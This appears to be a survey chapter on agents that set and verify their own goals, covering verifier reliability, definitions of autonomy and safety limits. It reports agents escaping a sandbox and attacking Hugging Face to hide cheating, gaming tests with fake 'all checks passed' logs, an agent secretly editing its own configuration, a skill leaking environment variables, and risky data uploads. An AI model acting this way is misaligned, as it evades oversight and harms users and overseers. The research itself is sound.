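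Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers by models from other families. A verifier accepted more wrong answers the more closely the other model's solutions resembled its own. Training a model to reason made it better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers, but reduced the gain from checking its own. One likely reason is that such models already check their work while solving a problem, so another check adds little.

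The kind of problem also mattered. A completed Sudoku is easy to check by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it, so a model that can't answer a question correctly can't reliably check an answer to it either.

A model may wrongly approve its own work without favouring it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight models were biased towards their own output, nine were biased against it and three showed almost no bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that much of the apparent preference, although not all of it, disappears after controlling for the quality of the evaluator. *PADMÉ* (2026) found no systematic preference when models judged their own attempts at agent tasks. Mistakes shared by the solver and the verifier explain more of the wrong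 approvals. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, verifiers preferred their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong. Hiding who wrote an answer would not fix this, because the verifier would still make the same mistake.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to produce answers did not make it better at checking them, while training it to check answers also made it better at producing them. Self-checking may still fail when an agent sets itself harder goals. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters taught itself to more reliably solve logic puzzles about two or three people, but it could not generate a good enough training signal to learn to solve puzzles about six to eight people.

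### Agents that check their own work

Agents can run commands and look at the results, so they have more evidence than a model that only rereads its answer. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They gave ten agents a set of command-line tasks. For each attempt, language-model judges identified the moment when the agent first had a complete solution and what its own checks then found. The team recreated the computer's state at that moment and ran the official test.

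The agents almost always checked their work. They passed 90% of the correct solutions but detected only 61% of the wrong ones. Only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. The formula gives this figure if about 31% of the first solutions were correct, with $f \approx 0.39$ and $m \approx 0.10$.

When an agent's check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. An agent should therefore trust a reported error more than a passed check. Checking was still worthwhile, because further work after the first complete solution raised the agents' success rates by an average of 25 percentage points. But the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

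People wrote these tasks and their official tests. An agent that sets itself a task has no official test to show what its own checks missed.

### Self-Challenging Agents

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, built a filter for tasks that a model writes for itself. The model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, first explores its environment, for example by looking up a customer's orders in a shop's database. It then writes four things:

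1. **An instruction** in words, such as to exchange a water bottle for one of a different material.
2. **A verification function**, a program that checks the database for the expected change.
3. **A working solution**, the commands that should make this change.
4. **Three failing examples**, such as the same exchange with the wrong payment card.

A program resets the database and runs the code. It keeps the task only if the solution passes the verification function and all three examples meant to fail do fail it. The team tried three versions of this filter to see what each part added, and one researcher examined 50 attempts at tasks from each version.

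| What the filter required | Tasks that passed | Main fault in those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| A verification function that runs | 47.7% | Impossible tasks |
| A working solution as well | 9.5% | Tests that accepted failures |
| Failing examples as well | 5.2% | Instructions that left out necessary information |

Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks but made false successes more common among the tasks that remained. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed tasks have a test that accepts anything, and the other 90 have a sound test. If the model solves only a tenth of the 90 correctly, 9 of them pass the filter, along with all 10 of the tasks with useless tests. Useless tests therefore rise from 10% of the proposed tasks to 53% of those kept. Requiring each test to reject the failing examples then removes the useless ones, because they accept every answer.

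With the full filter, the researcher found no false successes in the 50 attempts. This is strong evidence of an improvement, although with a sample of this size the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The model then trained on 800 of its own tasks, learning from the attempts that passed its tests. On separate tests written by people, its average success rate rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the model judged its own attempts without a coded test, reached only 12.9%. In that method the model also wrote tasks without exploring first, so the coded tests may not account for the whole difference. The success rate rose from 16.2% to 44.9% in web browsing but only from 2.5% to 4.2% in airline bookings.

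### What the filter misses

The filter checks whether the pieces of code agree with each other, but nothing checks that they agree with the instruction. In the water-bottle example, the agent's solution would return the bottle, its test would check for a return, and its failing examples might return the wrong bottle. The task would pass the filter even though the agent had misunderstood the instruction.

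Zhou and colleagues found a related problem in instructions such as "Help me return one of my latest orders". Only one particular order would pass the test, but the instruction didn't identify it. An agent that returned another recent order would fail, even though it had followed the instruction. The team left this problem open because detecting it requires understanding what the instruction leaves out.

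The filter also requires only one solution to pass, so it can keep a test that rejects every other valid solution. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this fault directly. It had 19 models write verifiers for 222 existing agent tasks, then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions, including valid alternatives, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool them.

Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. More reasoning effort barely changed its score. These results suggest that verifiers written by agents are still unreliable, although Li and colleagues consider correctness checks for generated environments well established.

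In one banking task, Astra's verifier allowed only commands on a list, which left out a harmless one for looking up a customer's past disputes, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. The agent had tested its verifier, but with a solution that also left out this command. That test never passed, and the agent submitted the verifier anyway.

In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, about nine in ten false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. Requiring one working solution to pass, as Zhou and colleagues do, should catch many of these verifiers, but not all. For half of the 16 faulty verifiers that Yin's team studied closely, the agent had tested only solutions that the mistaken rule allowed. A better test changes something the task leaves open, such as the order of two steps, and checks that the verifier still accepts the result.

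### Honest errors and gamed tests

An agent makes an honest error when it tries to do the task and both it and its test get something wrong. Examples are the water-bottle exchange and Eko's juggling record, which the agent cancelled when it noticed the miscount. An agent games a test when it makes the test pass in a way the task doesn't allow, for example by writing "all checks passed" into a log the test reads.

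*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) defines a false success claim as one in which the agent saw a positive result, often from its own check, and declared the task done, but the official verifier did not pass the work. This definition covers both honest errors and gaming, which look the same in the record. Correcting the test and running the agent again could distinguish them. An agent that had misunderstood the task would probably make the same mistake, while one that was exploiting the test would look for another gap.

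An agent can game a test without planning to, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour the test rewards. If the agent finds a gap in the test by chance, it may come to rely on it. An agent that also writes the test can make it easy before starting the task. The failing examples in Self-Challenging Agents limit this, but the same model chooses them and may leave out the failure that matters.

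Yin and colleagues' verifiers accepted between 0.8% and 13.6% of the solutions designed to fool them. A verifier can also score low on this measure because it rejects most solutions, including valid ones. On tasks that depended on the state of an environment, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the solutions designed to fool them, but only 23% of the valid ones.

### Goals that no available verifier can check

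Success at some goals depends on events that happen after the attempt or that the agent can't observe. If an agent sets itself the goal of writing a tutorial that helps beginners, it can check the length, run the code examples, and ask a language model whether the text is clear, but none of these checks measures whether beginners learn from it. An agent with no outside source also can't verify a factual answer that it doesn't already know, and taking a vote or calling the same model again adds no new information.

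Verifying that a task had no unwanted effects is also hard. A coded test can compare the world before and after the task, but only what the simulator or database records. Language-model judges are poor at identifying such effects. When Lù and colleagues had GPT-4o mini flag attempts with possible side effects, only about 7% of its warnings were correct.

For other goals, the standard for success exists only in the agent's own description. A program could check whether the cubes in an Eko agent's memorial to its lost ring form a heart, but no test can determine whether the heart is a fitting memorial.

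## What each system decides for itself and what is decided for it

An Eko agent that builds a heart out of cubes as a memorial to a lost ring needs some standard for judging whether a memorial is worth building. The table lists who or what supplies this standard, the goal space, the generator, the selector and the verifier.

| System | Goal space | Generator | Selector | Verifier | What makes a goal worthwhile |
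|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity rewards | None | None | None | None | Engineers' formula: error in prediction |
| CURIOUS | Engineers' modules and target regions | Random draw of a target | Learning progress | Engineers' distance tests | Engineers' formula: change in success rate |
| IMAGINE | The partner's sentences and new combinations of their words | Word swaps | Random draw | Classifier trained on the partner's descriptions | No ranking of goals |
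| LMA3 | Anything ChatGPT can describe in the kitchen | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, after an early phase of reusing past achievements | ChatGPT | Prompt for what is interesting or creative, and ChatGPT's training |
| POET | Courses built from engineers' list of obstacles | Random changes to existing courses | Filter on score and novelty | Engineers' score | Engineers' formula: neither too easy nor too hard, and unlike other courses |
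| OMNI-EPIC | Whatever a language model can program for the robot | Language model | Language model's check for interest | Code that a language model wrote | Prompt for what is interesting, and the model's training |
| Absolute Zero | Three kinds of Python task that researchers defined | The model in training | None, since the model tries every valid task | Python interpreter | Researchers' formula: rarely solved, but not never |
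| Voyager | Short tasks in words, minus those the team excluded | GPT-4 | GPT-4, in the same reply | Second call to GPT-4 | Team's prompt: discover as many diverse things as possible |
| AutoGPT and BabyAGI | Any task in words | Language model | Language model, with the user's approval in AutoGPT | No separate one | The user's objective |
| Eko | Anything the island and its commands allow | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Eko's own programs and notes | Persona file, and the model's training |

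### From a formula to a prompt

In the older systems, engineers wrote a rule for producing goals, such as the random draws in CURIOUS or the word swaps in IMAGINE. A language model produces the goals in six of the ten rows. In Voyager it also selects the goal in the same reply, which makes the choice harder to examine because there is no record of what else GPT-4 might have proposed. In CURIOUS, a developer can look up the probability that the system will practise each module.

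The standard in the last column has changed too. Curiosity rewards, CURIOUS and POET use a number that engineers defined. For LMA3, OMNI-EPIC and Voyager, researchers described what they wanted in a prompt. Nachkov and colleagues use the term "programmed curiosity" for the line in their prompt that encourages exploration. Eko's standard probably came mostly from its model's training, since the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the persona file.

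This shift is not strictly chronological. Absolute Zero, from 2025, still uses a formula because it trains its task setter by reinforcement learning, which needs a numerical reward for each task.

The advantage of a formula is that a developer can work out what it will favour before running anything. For example, a developer can calculate that a rule preferring a 50% success rate will keep choosing a coin toss. A developer has to run a model to find out what it will rate as interesting, and the answer may change when a new model replaces it, even if the prompt stays the same.

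A prompt can express a preference for making a pickaxe over rearranging silverware again. But that preference depends on what the tasks are about, so it would not count as intrinsic motivation under Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition.

None of these agents started by writing its own standard. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes current systems as mostly reactive, driven by prompts, predefined objectives or reward functions. That description fits the last column of the table well, but it fits the generator column less well because the prompts did not mention some of the content there, such as the memorial to a ring.

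### Three answers to whose goals these are

Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it generates its own goals and learning signals. They note in their survey that engineers can often make a system that receives its goals from outside autotelic by building the goal generator into the agent. For example, if the robot arm in the hindsight relabelling experiments had drawn its own random targets, it would have met the definition without behaving any differently.

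Nachkov and colleagues stress that an agent's implementation or system prompt always constrains the goals it sets, even if the prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". They are interested in agents that appear to choose their own goals because their behaviour looks unbounded from the outside. This is consistent with the survey, which never claims that an autotelic agent is free of its programming.

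An essay in the online magazine Social Europe defines agency much more strictly, as "the capacity to originate own goals", and proposes testing for it by whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The essay refers to a recent paper by the same author, almost certainly *Can machines replace human workers?* by Fernandez Macias (2026), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. That paper divides human work into carrying out steps that someone can specify and exercising judgement, and concludes that machines can replace people only in the first. It also concludes that AI only simulates agency, because a system with real agency could refuse and resist as workers can. The paper argues from definitions and reports no experiments.

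The essay applies the test to an incident from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. By the essay's account, at least 30% of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents found a way to cheat but wrongly assumed that a scorer would check their methods, so they attacked the platform to learn how the scorer worked and to hide the cheating. The essay argues that the agents were being obedient, because agents with goals of their own would have questioned such absurd tasks or tried to break out to be free.

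One difficulty is that people also carry out absurd orders. The author replies that what matters is whether someone *can* refuse. A person who complies has to overcome their own judgement or discomfort, whereas these systems have no ends that could conflict with an order. But if people can comply without losing the ability to refuse, the agents' compliance doesn't show that they lack it. The reply also assumes that the agents have no ends of their own, which the incident was supposed to demonstrate.

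A few agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. The author attributes this to chance because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. That is plausible, but the agents may also have faced different situations in those runs. An agent with its own goals also might not want to be free. Eko's agents may not have wanted anything, and the goals they pursued were mostly to stack cubes.

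Designers can also easily build in refusal. The prompt that Nachkov and colleagues wrote lets their agent modify or replace a user's task. An agent that did either would be declining the task because its designers had allowed it to. The test must therefore require the refusal to come from the agent's own values, which brings back the original question of what makes a value its own.

### Autonomy over means and over goals

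Older work on software agents makes more precise distinctions. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, separates executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy decides how to reach a goal, while one with motivational autonomy has goals of its own. AutoGPT has a good deal of executive autonomy. When it decided to save links to a file, it was choosing a way to reach its user's goal.

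Castelfranchi also treats autonomy as a relation in his lecture slides *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), where an agent is autonomous from someone or something, in a certain context and with respect to a certain goal. The CURIOUS arm, for instance, chooses its next module itself but depends entirely on engineers for the list of modules, a difference that a single label for the whole arm would hide.

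An agent can also adopt someone else's goal. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) summarises Conte and Castelfranchi's principle that an agent does this only if it believes that doing so serves a goal it already has. For example, a baker adopts a customer's goal of having bread because she wants to earn a living. AutoGPT's loop puts the user's goal straight into the prompt without any such check, so by this principle the program doesn't adopt the goal. Castelfranchi's slides have a separate category for goals that someone writes into an agent without giving it a choice.

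If every adopted goal has to serve an earlier one, the chain needs a starting point. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, supply one. They define three kinds of thing, each a special case of the one before:

- An **object** has features and can take part in actions. A coffee cup on an empty table is an object.
- An **agent** is an object with at least one goal, which may be someone else's. The cup becomes an agent when it holds somebody's coffee, because it then serves that person's purpose.
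- An **autonomous agent** also has at least one *motivation*, a desire or preference that can give rise to goals.

In Luck and d'Inverno's framework, a goal describes a state of the world, whereas a motivation can lead to goals without describing such a state. Greed, for example, can lead to the goal of robbing a bank. Learning progress fits this description of a motivation well, because it specifies no arrangement of cubes but leads the CURIOUS arm to practise putting a cube at a particular point. BabyAGI's user, by contrast, supplied a goal when she asked for a weather report. Luck and d'Inverno left open how motivations produce goals, and the selection rule in CURIOUS is one answer.

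Luck and d'Inverno's example of an autonomous agent is a robot on a production line with three motivations: achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally sets itself the goal of attaching a tyre to a car, but it may decide to recharge when its power runs low or to pause when it is close to overheating. They call it autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its situation rather than having them imposed. But they define the robot's achievement as fixing tyres onto cars, which is the factory's purpose.

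### The argument from built-in drives

The tyre robot is a good example for anyone who doubts that such goals belong to the agent. The argument has three steps:

1. The agent's goals come from a drive, such as a reward for learning progress or an instruction to be curious.
2. Somebody else put that drive there.
3. A goal that comes from a drive somebody else put there is not the agent's own.

The first two steps are broadly true of the goal-setting systems in the table, if training on human text counts as giving a system a drive. The third step is weak because people don't choose their basic drives either. A child doesn't decide to be hungry or curious, and she learns from her parents and friends which games and careers are worth wanting. If evolution and culture count as "somebody else", then by the same reasoning no person has goals of their own. Castelfranchi lists both evolution and design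 as sources of inborn goals.

Limiting the third step to deliberate design would exclude evolution, which has no purposes. The step would still apply to the factory, whose owners want tyres on cars, but also to parents who deliberately shape their children. If a father raises his daughter to love the violin, and at forty she still plays every evening for pleasure, few people would say that her wish to play is really his.

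Another way is to require that the agent can revise its drives. The daughter could give up the violin, and a hungry person can fast, but the CURIOUS arm can't stop valuing learning progress. This separates people from most of the systems in the table. However, the requirement concerns what an agent can do with its drives now, and someone could accept it without caring where the drives came from. The ability to revise drives is also a matter of degree, since a woman who gives up the violin usually does so for something else she values, and she didn't choose all of those values either.

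Eko is a harder case because it can rewrite its own memory files, so it could in principle give itself a new standard. The agent that tightened its juggling test changed how it checked whether it had met a goal, but not which goals it considered worth pursuing.

Luck and d'Inverno, whose definition depends on motivations, accept that designers supply them. In a later note, *Autonomy*, they write that nobody can externally control an agent that is autonomous in their strict sense, but that designers can guide it by choosing its motivations. The fact that designers supplied a drive is therefore a poor reason to deny that a goal is the agent's own. A better reason is that the agent has little ability to revise the drive, which is true of most of these systems.

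### Where rewards come from

The comparison with evolution would be weaker if evolved drives aimed only at survival and reproduction. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) used simulations to test whether they do. They begin by arguing that an animal's reward signal always arises inside its body, for example in the dopamine system, and not in the outside world as usually pictured. The signal's location therefore doesn't distinguish the animal's own motives from imposed ones.

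They then separate reward, which an agent learns from during its life, from fitness, which measures how well that life went. If agent $A$ learns with reward function $r$ in an environment $E$, it produces a life history $h$, and $F(h)$ is its fitness. The best reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness over many environments:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[F(h)\right]$$

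In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry. Water earned nothing, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. The team tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one produced the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
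| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry most of the time, so the top row mattered most. That row includes a small penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on fitness alone included such a penalty. If avoiding thirst was too rewarding, the agent didn't eat often enough.

In the second experiment, food was in boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat the food immediately, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent did then could directly affect its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less for a half-opened box than for most other situations. The agent therefore practised opening empty boxes and could exploit the food as soon as it arrived. An agent rewarded only for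 eating still had to learn that boxes contained food.

An observer who saw only the first half would probably say the agent liked opening boxes. The search had selected this reward because it led to more eating, but the agent's reward in that half came from opening boxes. So a drive can exist because it serves one end and still lead an agent to pursue another for its own sake. This supports the reply to the argument from built-in drives.

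The support is limited because Singh and colleagues wrote the fitness function and searched through the rewards by computer, which makes their "evolution" look a lot like engineering. Their agents also had no explicit goals and couldn't change their rewards, so they would fail a test of revision, as CURIOUS does.

### Disagreements about words

Some of the dispute disappears once each side defines autonomy. In a chapter also titled *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe distinguish the ability to generate goals, which they treat as absolute, from independence of other agents, which they treat as a matter of degree. An agent can generate its own goal and still need help to reach it. They admit in passing that the ability to generate goals might also come in degrees, which would bring them closer to Castelfranchi.

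*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines autonomy differently. It calls an agent autonomous if nobody retains authority over how it pursues its goal, regardless of where the goal came from. By this definition, a self-driving car is not autonomous if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, but an agent would be autonomous if its owner wrote all its goals at the start and then gave up control.

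Applied to two of the systems, the definitions give different answers without disagreeing about any fact:

| Definition | AutoGPT | Eko |
|---|---|---|
| Autotelic: generates its own goals and learning signals (Colas and colleagues) | No, it works towards the user's goals | Yes, if its own checks on success count as learning signals |
| Autonomous: goals arise from motivations (Luck and d'Inverno) | No, the user supplies the first goal | Yes, if a persona or a trained tendency counts as a motivation |
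| Autonomous: nobody retains authority (*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*) | No, the user can quit | Unclear, since the researchers set no goal but could stop the run |
| Real agency: originates goals and can refuse (Social Europe) | No | No, like all current AI agents |

The Social Europe essay gives a practical reason for reserving the word "agency". If people believe that AI systems have it, companies may find it easier to blame the systems for what they do. That is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it isn't evidence about whether the systems have agency. Responsibility also doesn't have to depend on that. Under the definition in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, the owner of an autonomous agent may still be legally responsible.

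### Observations that would separate the positions

The disagreement over whether current agents have ends that can conflict with an order is factual, and researchers could test it. They could let several Eko agents build monuments, then order each one to clear the island, and give the same order to comparison agents with blank memory files on islands with identical monuments. They should count actions, such as delaying or clearing everything except the monument, because a language model can easily produce a moving protest. They should also run each agent many times from the same saved state, since the essay's author attributes the refusals at Hugging Face to chance.

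If both groups obeyed equally often, that would support his claim that these systems have nothing to overcome. If the builders spared their monuments in 80% of runs and the others in 10%, chance would not explain the refusals. Something in the builders' files would be making them less likely to obey the order.

Another test follows from Castelfranchi's definition of goal adoption, in which an agent holds an adopted goal only while it believes the other party has that goal. Researchers could tell an agent halfway through a task that nobody wants the result any more. An agent that had adopted the goal should stop, while one with its own reasons might carry on. But carrying on wouldn't prove that the goal was the agent's own, because leftover notes can also keep an agent going, as they apparently did in o3's search for a spreadsheet.

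A third experiment would remove the permission to replace a user's task from Nachkov and colleagues' prompt. If the agent then never replaced a task, its apparent independence came from the prompt. If it still did, researchers would have to look for the source in the model's training.

None of these experiments could show whether a goal that someone else designed can become an agent's own. Two people could agree on every result and still disagree about that, as they might about the violinist.

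## Setting deliberate limits on self-chosen goals

Pursuing a goal may affect other people, no matter whose goal it is. An agent limited to ten approved goals is easy to control but soon has nothing left to learn. If it can choose any goal, it may keep learning for a long time, but it may also eventually choose a harmful one.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) calls this a tension between creativity and control. It describes two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency assigns the research and restricts what scientists share, so that society may never develop the technology.

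Ecoffet and colleagues see the main difficulty as the designer's indirect influence over what an open-ended system produces, which they compare to a regulator's influence over an economy. An engineer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but someone who hopes to evolve intelligence might reward only survival and reproduction and trust that intelligence will appear along the way. Their examples from biology don't settle how well indirect control works. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

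### Why approving today's goals may not be enough

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, apply this concern to systems built on language models. Their strongest argument starts from the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues, under which something harder to predict always comes later. If $h(A_{t'})$ is the harm that a future product $A_{t'}$ would do, and $M_t$ is what an observer has learned by time $t$, the estimated risk is

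$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t]$$

A product is acceptable if this risk is at most some threshold $\epsilon$. Even if the next few products are acceptable, a later one may not be. Suppose a developer approves an office assistant's self-chosen goals of sorting files and renaming folders. Months later, the assistant has learned to write scripts and sets itself the goal of simplifying folder permissions. The earlier approvals are little evidence that this new goal is acceptable.

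The best reply is that a goal can be hard to predict without being dangerous. For example, nobody can predict the next hundred arrangements the three-block arm would make in a locked, empty room with foam blocks, but if $h(a) \leq \epsilon$ for every outcome $a$ that the arm can bring about, then $R_t \leq \epsilon$ at all times. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a failure of alignment with human values over time. Hughes and colleagues regard open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration and suggest that existing methods for safe exploration might help.

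This reply depends on knowing the worst an agent can do. That is easy to know for an agent handling foam blocks but very hard for one with an email account and a command line, so the argument still applies to the systems that Sheth and colleagues worry about most.

They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two must worsen the third. Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained over 300,000 users in 60 days while its public library of skills grew past 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library. This is a good example of growth outpacing safety, but it doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. Some limits may reduce novelty very little, depending on where the designer puts them.

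### Limiting the goals an agent can represent

GANGSTR, a simulated agent that moves five blocks, describes its goals by relations between blocks, such as "close to". Five blocks make ten pairs, so this one relation gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, some of which are physically impossible. The agent begins with easy arrangements and works up to pyramids and stacks of five. The relations give it many goals to discover, but no combination of them describes hitting a person.

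However, the limit applies only to the agent's goals, not to the side effects of pursuing them. For example, the agent could knock a glass off the table while building a pyramid. The limit also excludes harmless goals that the relations can't express, such as lining up the blocks by colour.

A language model can represent almost any goal, so a designer has to narrow the range again. Voyager did this with a fixed task format, but only requested it in a prompt. To enforce the format, a program would have to reject every reply that didn't follow it.

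### Filtering what the agent proposes

A filter rejects individual proposals while leaving the goal space open. OMNI-EPIC used one to remove dull tasks, and a filter can also remove dangerous ones. In *AutoRT* (2024), a language model follows a written "robot constitution" when proposing tasks for robots, then reviews its own proposals. Of the 214 tasks that remained after this review, 200 (93%) were safe and feasible.

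That figure makes the filter look better than it was. It rejected only 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks, or 55%. Most of the 93% came from proposals that were already suitable, since even if the filter rejected no suitable tasks by mistake, 200 of the original 231 (87%) were suitable before filtering. "Unsuitable" also covers tasks the robot couldn't do, so the filter's success rate on dangerous tasks could be higher or lower than 55%.

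A self-directed agent can propose the same unsuitable goal many times. If a filter catches the goal 55% of the time and the agent proposes it in three different wordings, at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%, assuming the three decisions are independent. A filter that remembers rejected goals and compares new proposals with them would reduce this problem.

*AutoRT* also compared prompts with and without the constitution. The share of safe tasks was highest when the prompts for both proposing and reviewing tasks included it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) continues work on such rules.

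### Giving the agent a teacher

In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) observe that an agent that decided everything for itself, without regard for anyone's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They propose agents that choose their own goals but let a teacher influence the choice. They base this on guided play, in which a child explores freely and an adult occasionally steps in.

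The teacher can influence which goals the agent is able to represent or which of them it tends to pick. IMAGINE's partner influenced what the agent could represent by describing some interactions and leaving out others. But the agent can still invent goals the partner left out. If the partner describes only going to a cup, going to a knife and grasping a cup, the agent can swap one word and invent the goal of grasping a knife.

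GANGSTR's teacher takes a more active part. It keeps a copy of the agent's map of discovered goals and suggests one at the edge of the map. If the agent reaches that goal, the teacher suggests another one block move beyond it. The agent remembers both goals and can practise them alone. *Help Me Explore* (2022) varied how often the teacher made suggestions. Suggestions in one episode out of a thousand were enough to start the agent towards mastering the goals, and it learned faster with suggestions in 5% or 20% of episodes than in all of them.

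So a teacher can, with little effort, greatly influence at least which goals an agent discovers. But the teacher never tried to keep the agent away from a goal, as a safety limit requires, and the agent immediately pursued every suggestion. Sigaud and colleagues want later agents to weigh a teacher's goals against their own, so that some agents would be more teachable than others, as some children are. Such agents might also reject a teacher's warnings.

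### Containing the world

The Eko researchers put hardly any limits on goals and restricted the agents' environment instead. The agents in the main experiment could not reach the internet, the simulator's code or each other's runs, and the hourly reset undid any damage to the island.

*Is this machine playing?* argues that an agent, like a child, should be free to play in suitable settings and should strictly follow instructions everywhere else. It gives a car on the road and a robot in a factory as examples of agents that should not improvise. The paper also warns that training agents only to play could upset this balance and weaken people's control over them.

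The island is some evidence against a strict trilemma, since isolated agents still invented sports, monuments and experiments. Isolation removed one kind of novelty, which was the contact some early agents had started between runs, but the researchers had the most reason to prevent that kind.

The proposal depends on keeping the agent inside the playground, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of a test environment. It also requires the agent to behave differently once it leaves the playground, which the team has not tested. The experienced Eko agents later worked on goals that the team set for them, but none of those goals required an agent to give up something it had chosen.

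Skills learned in a contained world may also fail outside it. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a simple way to study this, which is to change some of the physical constants in POET's obstacle courses and see how well the trained walkers perform.

These limits are all weaker if the agent can edit them. Eko's persona file was read-only because of an instruction in the file. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file, and that people noticed only two weeks later. A designer can avoid this by storing the rules where the agent has no write permission.

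### Harmless goals and harmful methods

A filter that checks only the goal can't account for how the agent will pursue it. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for collecting dirt. It could puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever, even though any reasonable filter would allow the goal of collecting dirt.

A saved skill can introduce a harmful method long after the agent learned it. In a case from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), an agent set up a service that sent data about a group of computers to another machine. In a later session, it had the ordinary task of writing a script that builds software and reports on each build. It looked up a skill it had saved about such reports and added a command that sent out the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords.

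A safeguard called SafeEvolve retires risky skills and considers risk before reusing others. With it, none of the three later tasks in this case ended in harm, compared with two without it. However, the agent completed only two of the three tasks, down from all three. This is a single case, and the researchers supplied the tasks.

Even a perfect filter on goals might not keep an agent safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that experience from harmless tasks alone could make agents less safe in high-risk situations. They attribute this to the experience being all about carrying out tasks, which strengthens the tendency to act. Adding examples of refusal reduced the problem, but the agents then refused too much. An agent that practises only approved goals would build up the same one-sided experience.

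The stated goal may also poorly describe what the agent does, as with Eko's false juggling record. Conversely, a filter that searched for threatening language would have flagged the "uh-oh" passage from Absolute Zero, although the model was only working on programming exercises.

### The "Shadow Self" study

In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often language-model agents use harmful methods when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A language model wrote the test scenarios, each with a role for the agent, a problem, a set of tools, and messages that made a risky shortcut tempting. Every scenario also had a safe solution. In one example, an agent summarises patient records for an overwhelmed hospital and has a tool that can upload files to an outside service. The risky action is to send the records there for faster processing.

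Automatic checks reduced 2,500 candidate scenarios to 1,396 for the smaller of two test sets. Each agent could make up to ten tool calls per attempt, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had taken the risky action. People agreed with this judgement 95% of the time on a sample of 60 attempts.

The average rate of risky actions across 21 agents was 20.9%. Claude 4.5 had the lowest rate, 10.7%, and a small Qwen3 model had the highest, 25.6%. The rate was 41.5% in scenarios about disclosing sensitive data and 0.3% in those about blackmail. Chen and colleagues read 20 of the failures and found that in 16 the agent had recognised the competing values but put another value, such as speed, ahead of safety.

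Further tests on GPT-4.1 varied how the model met the risky action:

| Test | Share of cases with the risky choice |
|---|---|
| Model judges whether the action is ethical | 3.25% |
| Model picks between the risky and the safe action | 13.5% |
| Model acts in the full scenario | 20% |
| Full scenario, with an instruction to avoid illegal or unethical behaviour | 17% |
| Full scenario, with a risk-averse persona | 17% |
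| Full scenario, with a risk-tolerant persona | 25.75% |

The first and third rows are the most relevant to filters. GPT-4.1 rarely approved of the risky action when it read a description, but took it in a fifth of the full scenarios. A model that reviews its own plans in the abstract may therefore reject actions that it would later take. The safety instruction prevented risky actions in about 8% of the scenarios and caused new ones in about 5%. A separate safety model that read the finished attempts did even worse. It flagged six of 400 attempts (1.5%), and only one of those was among the 80 that GPT-4o had judged risky.

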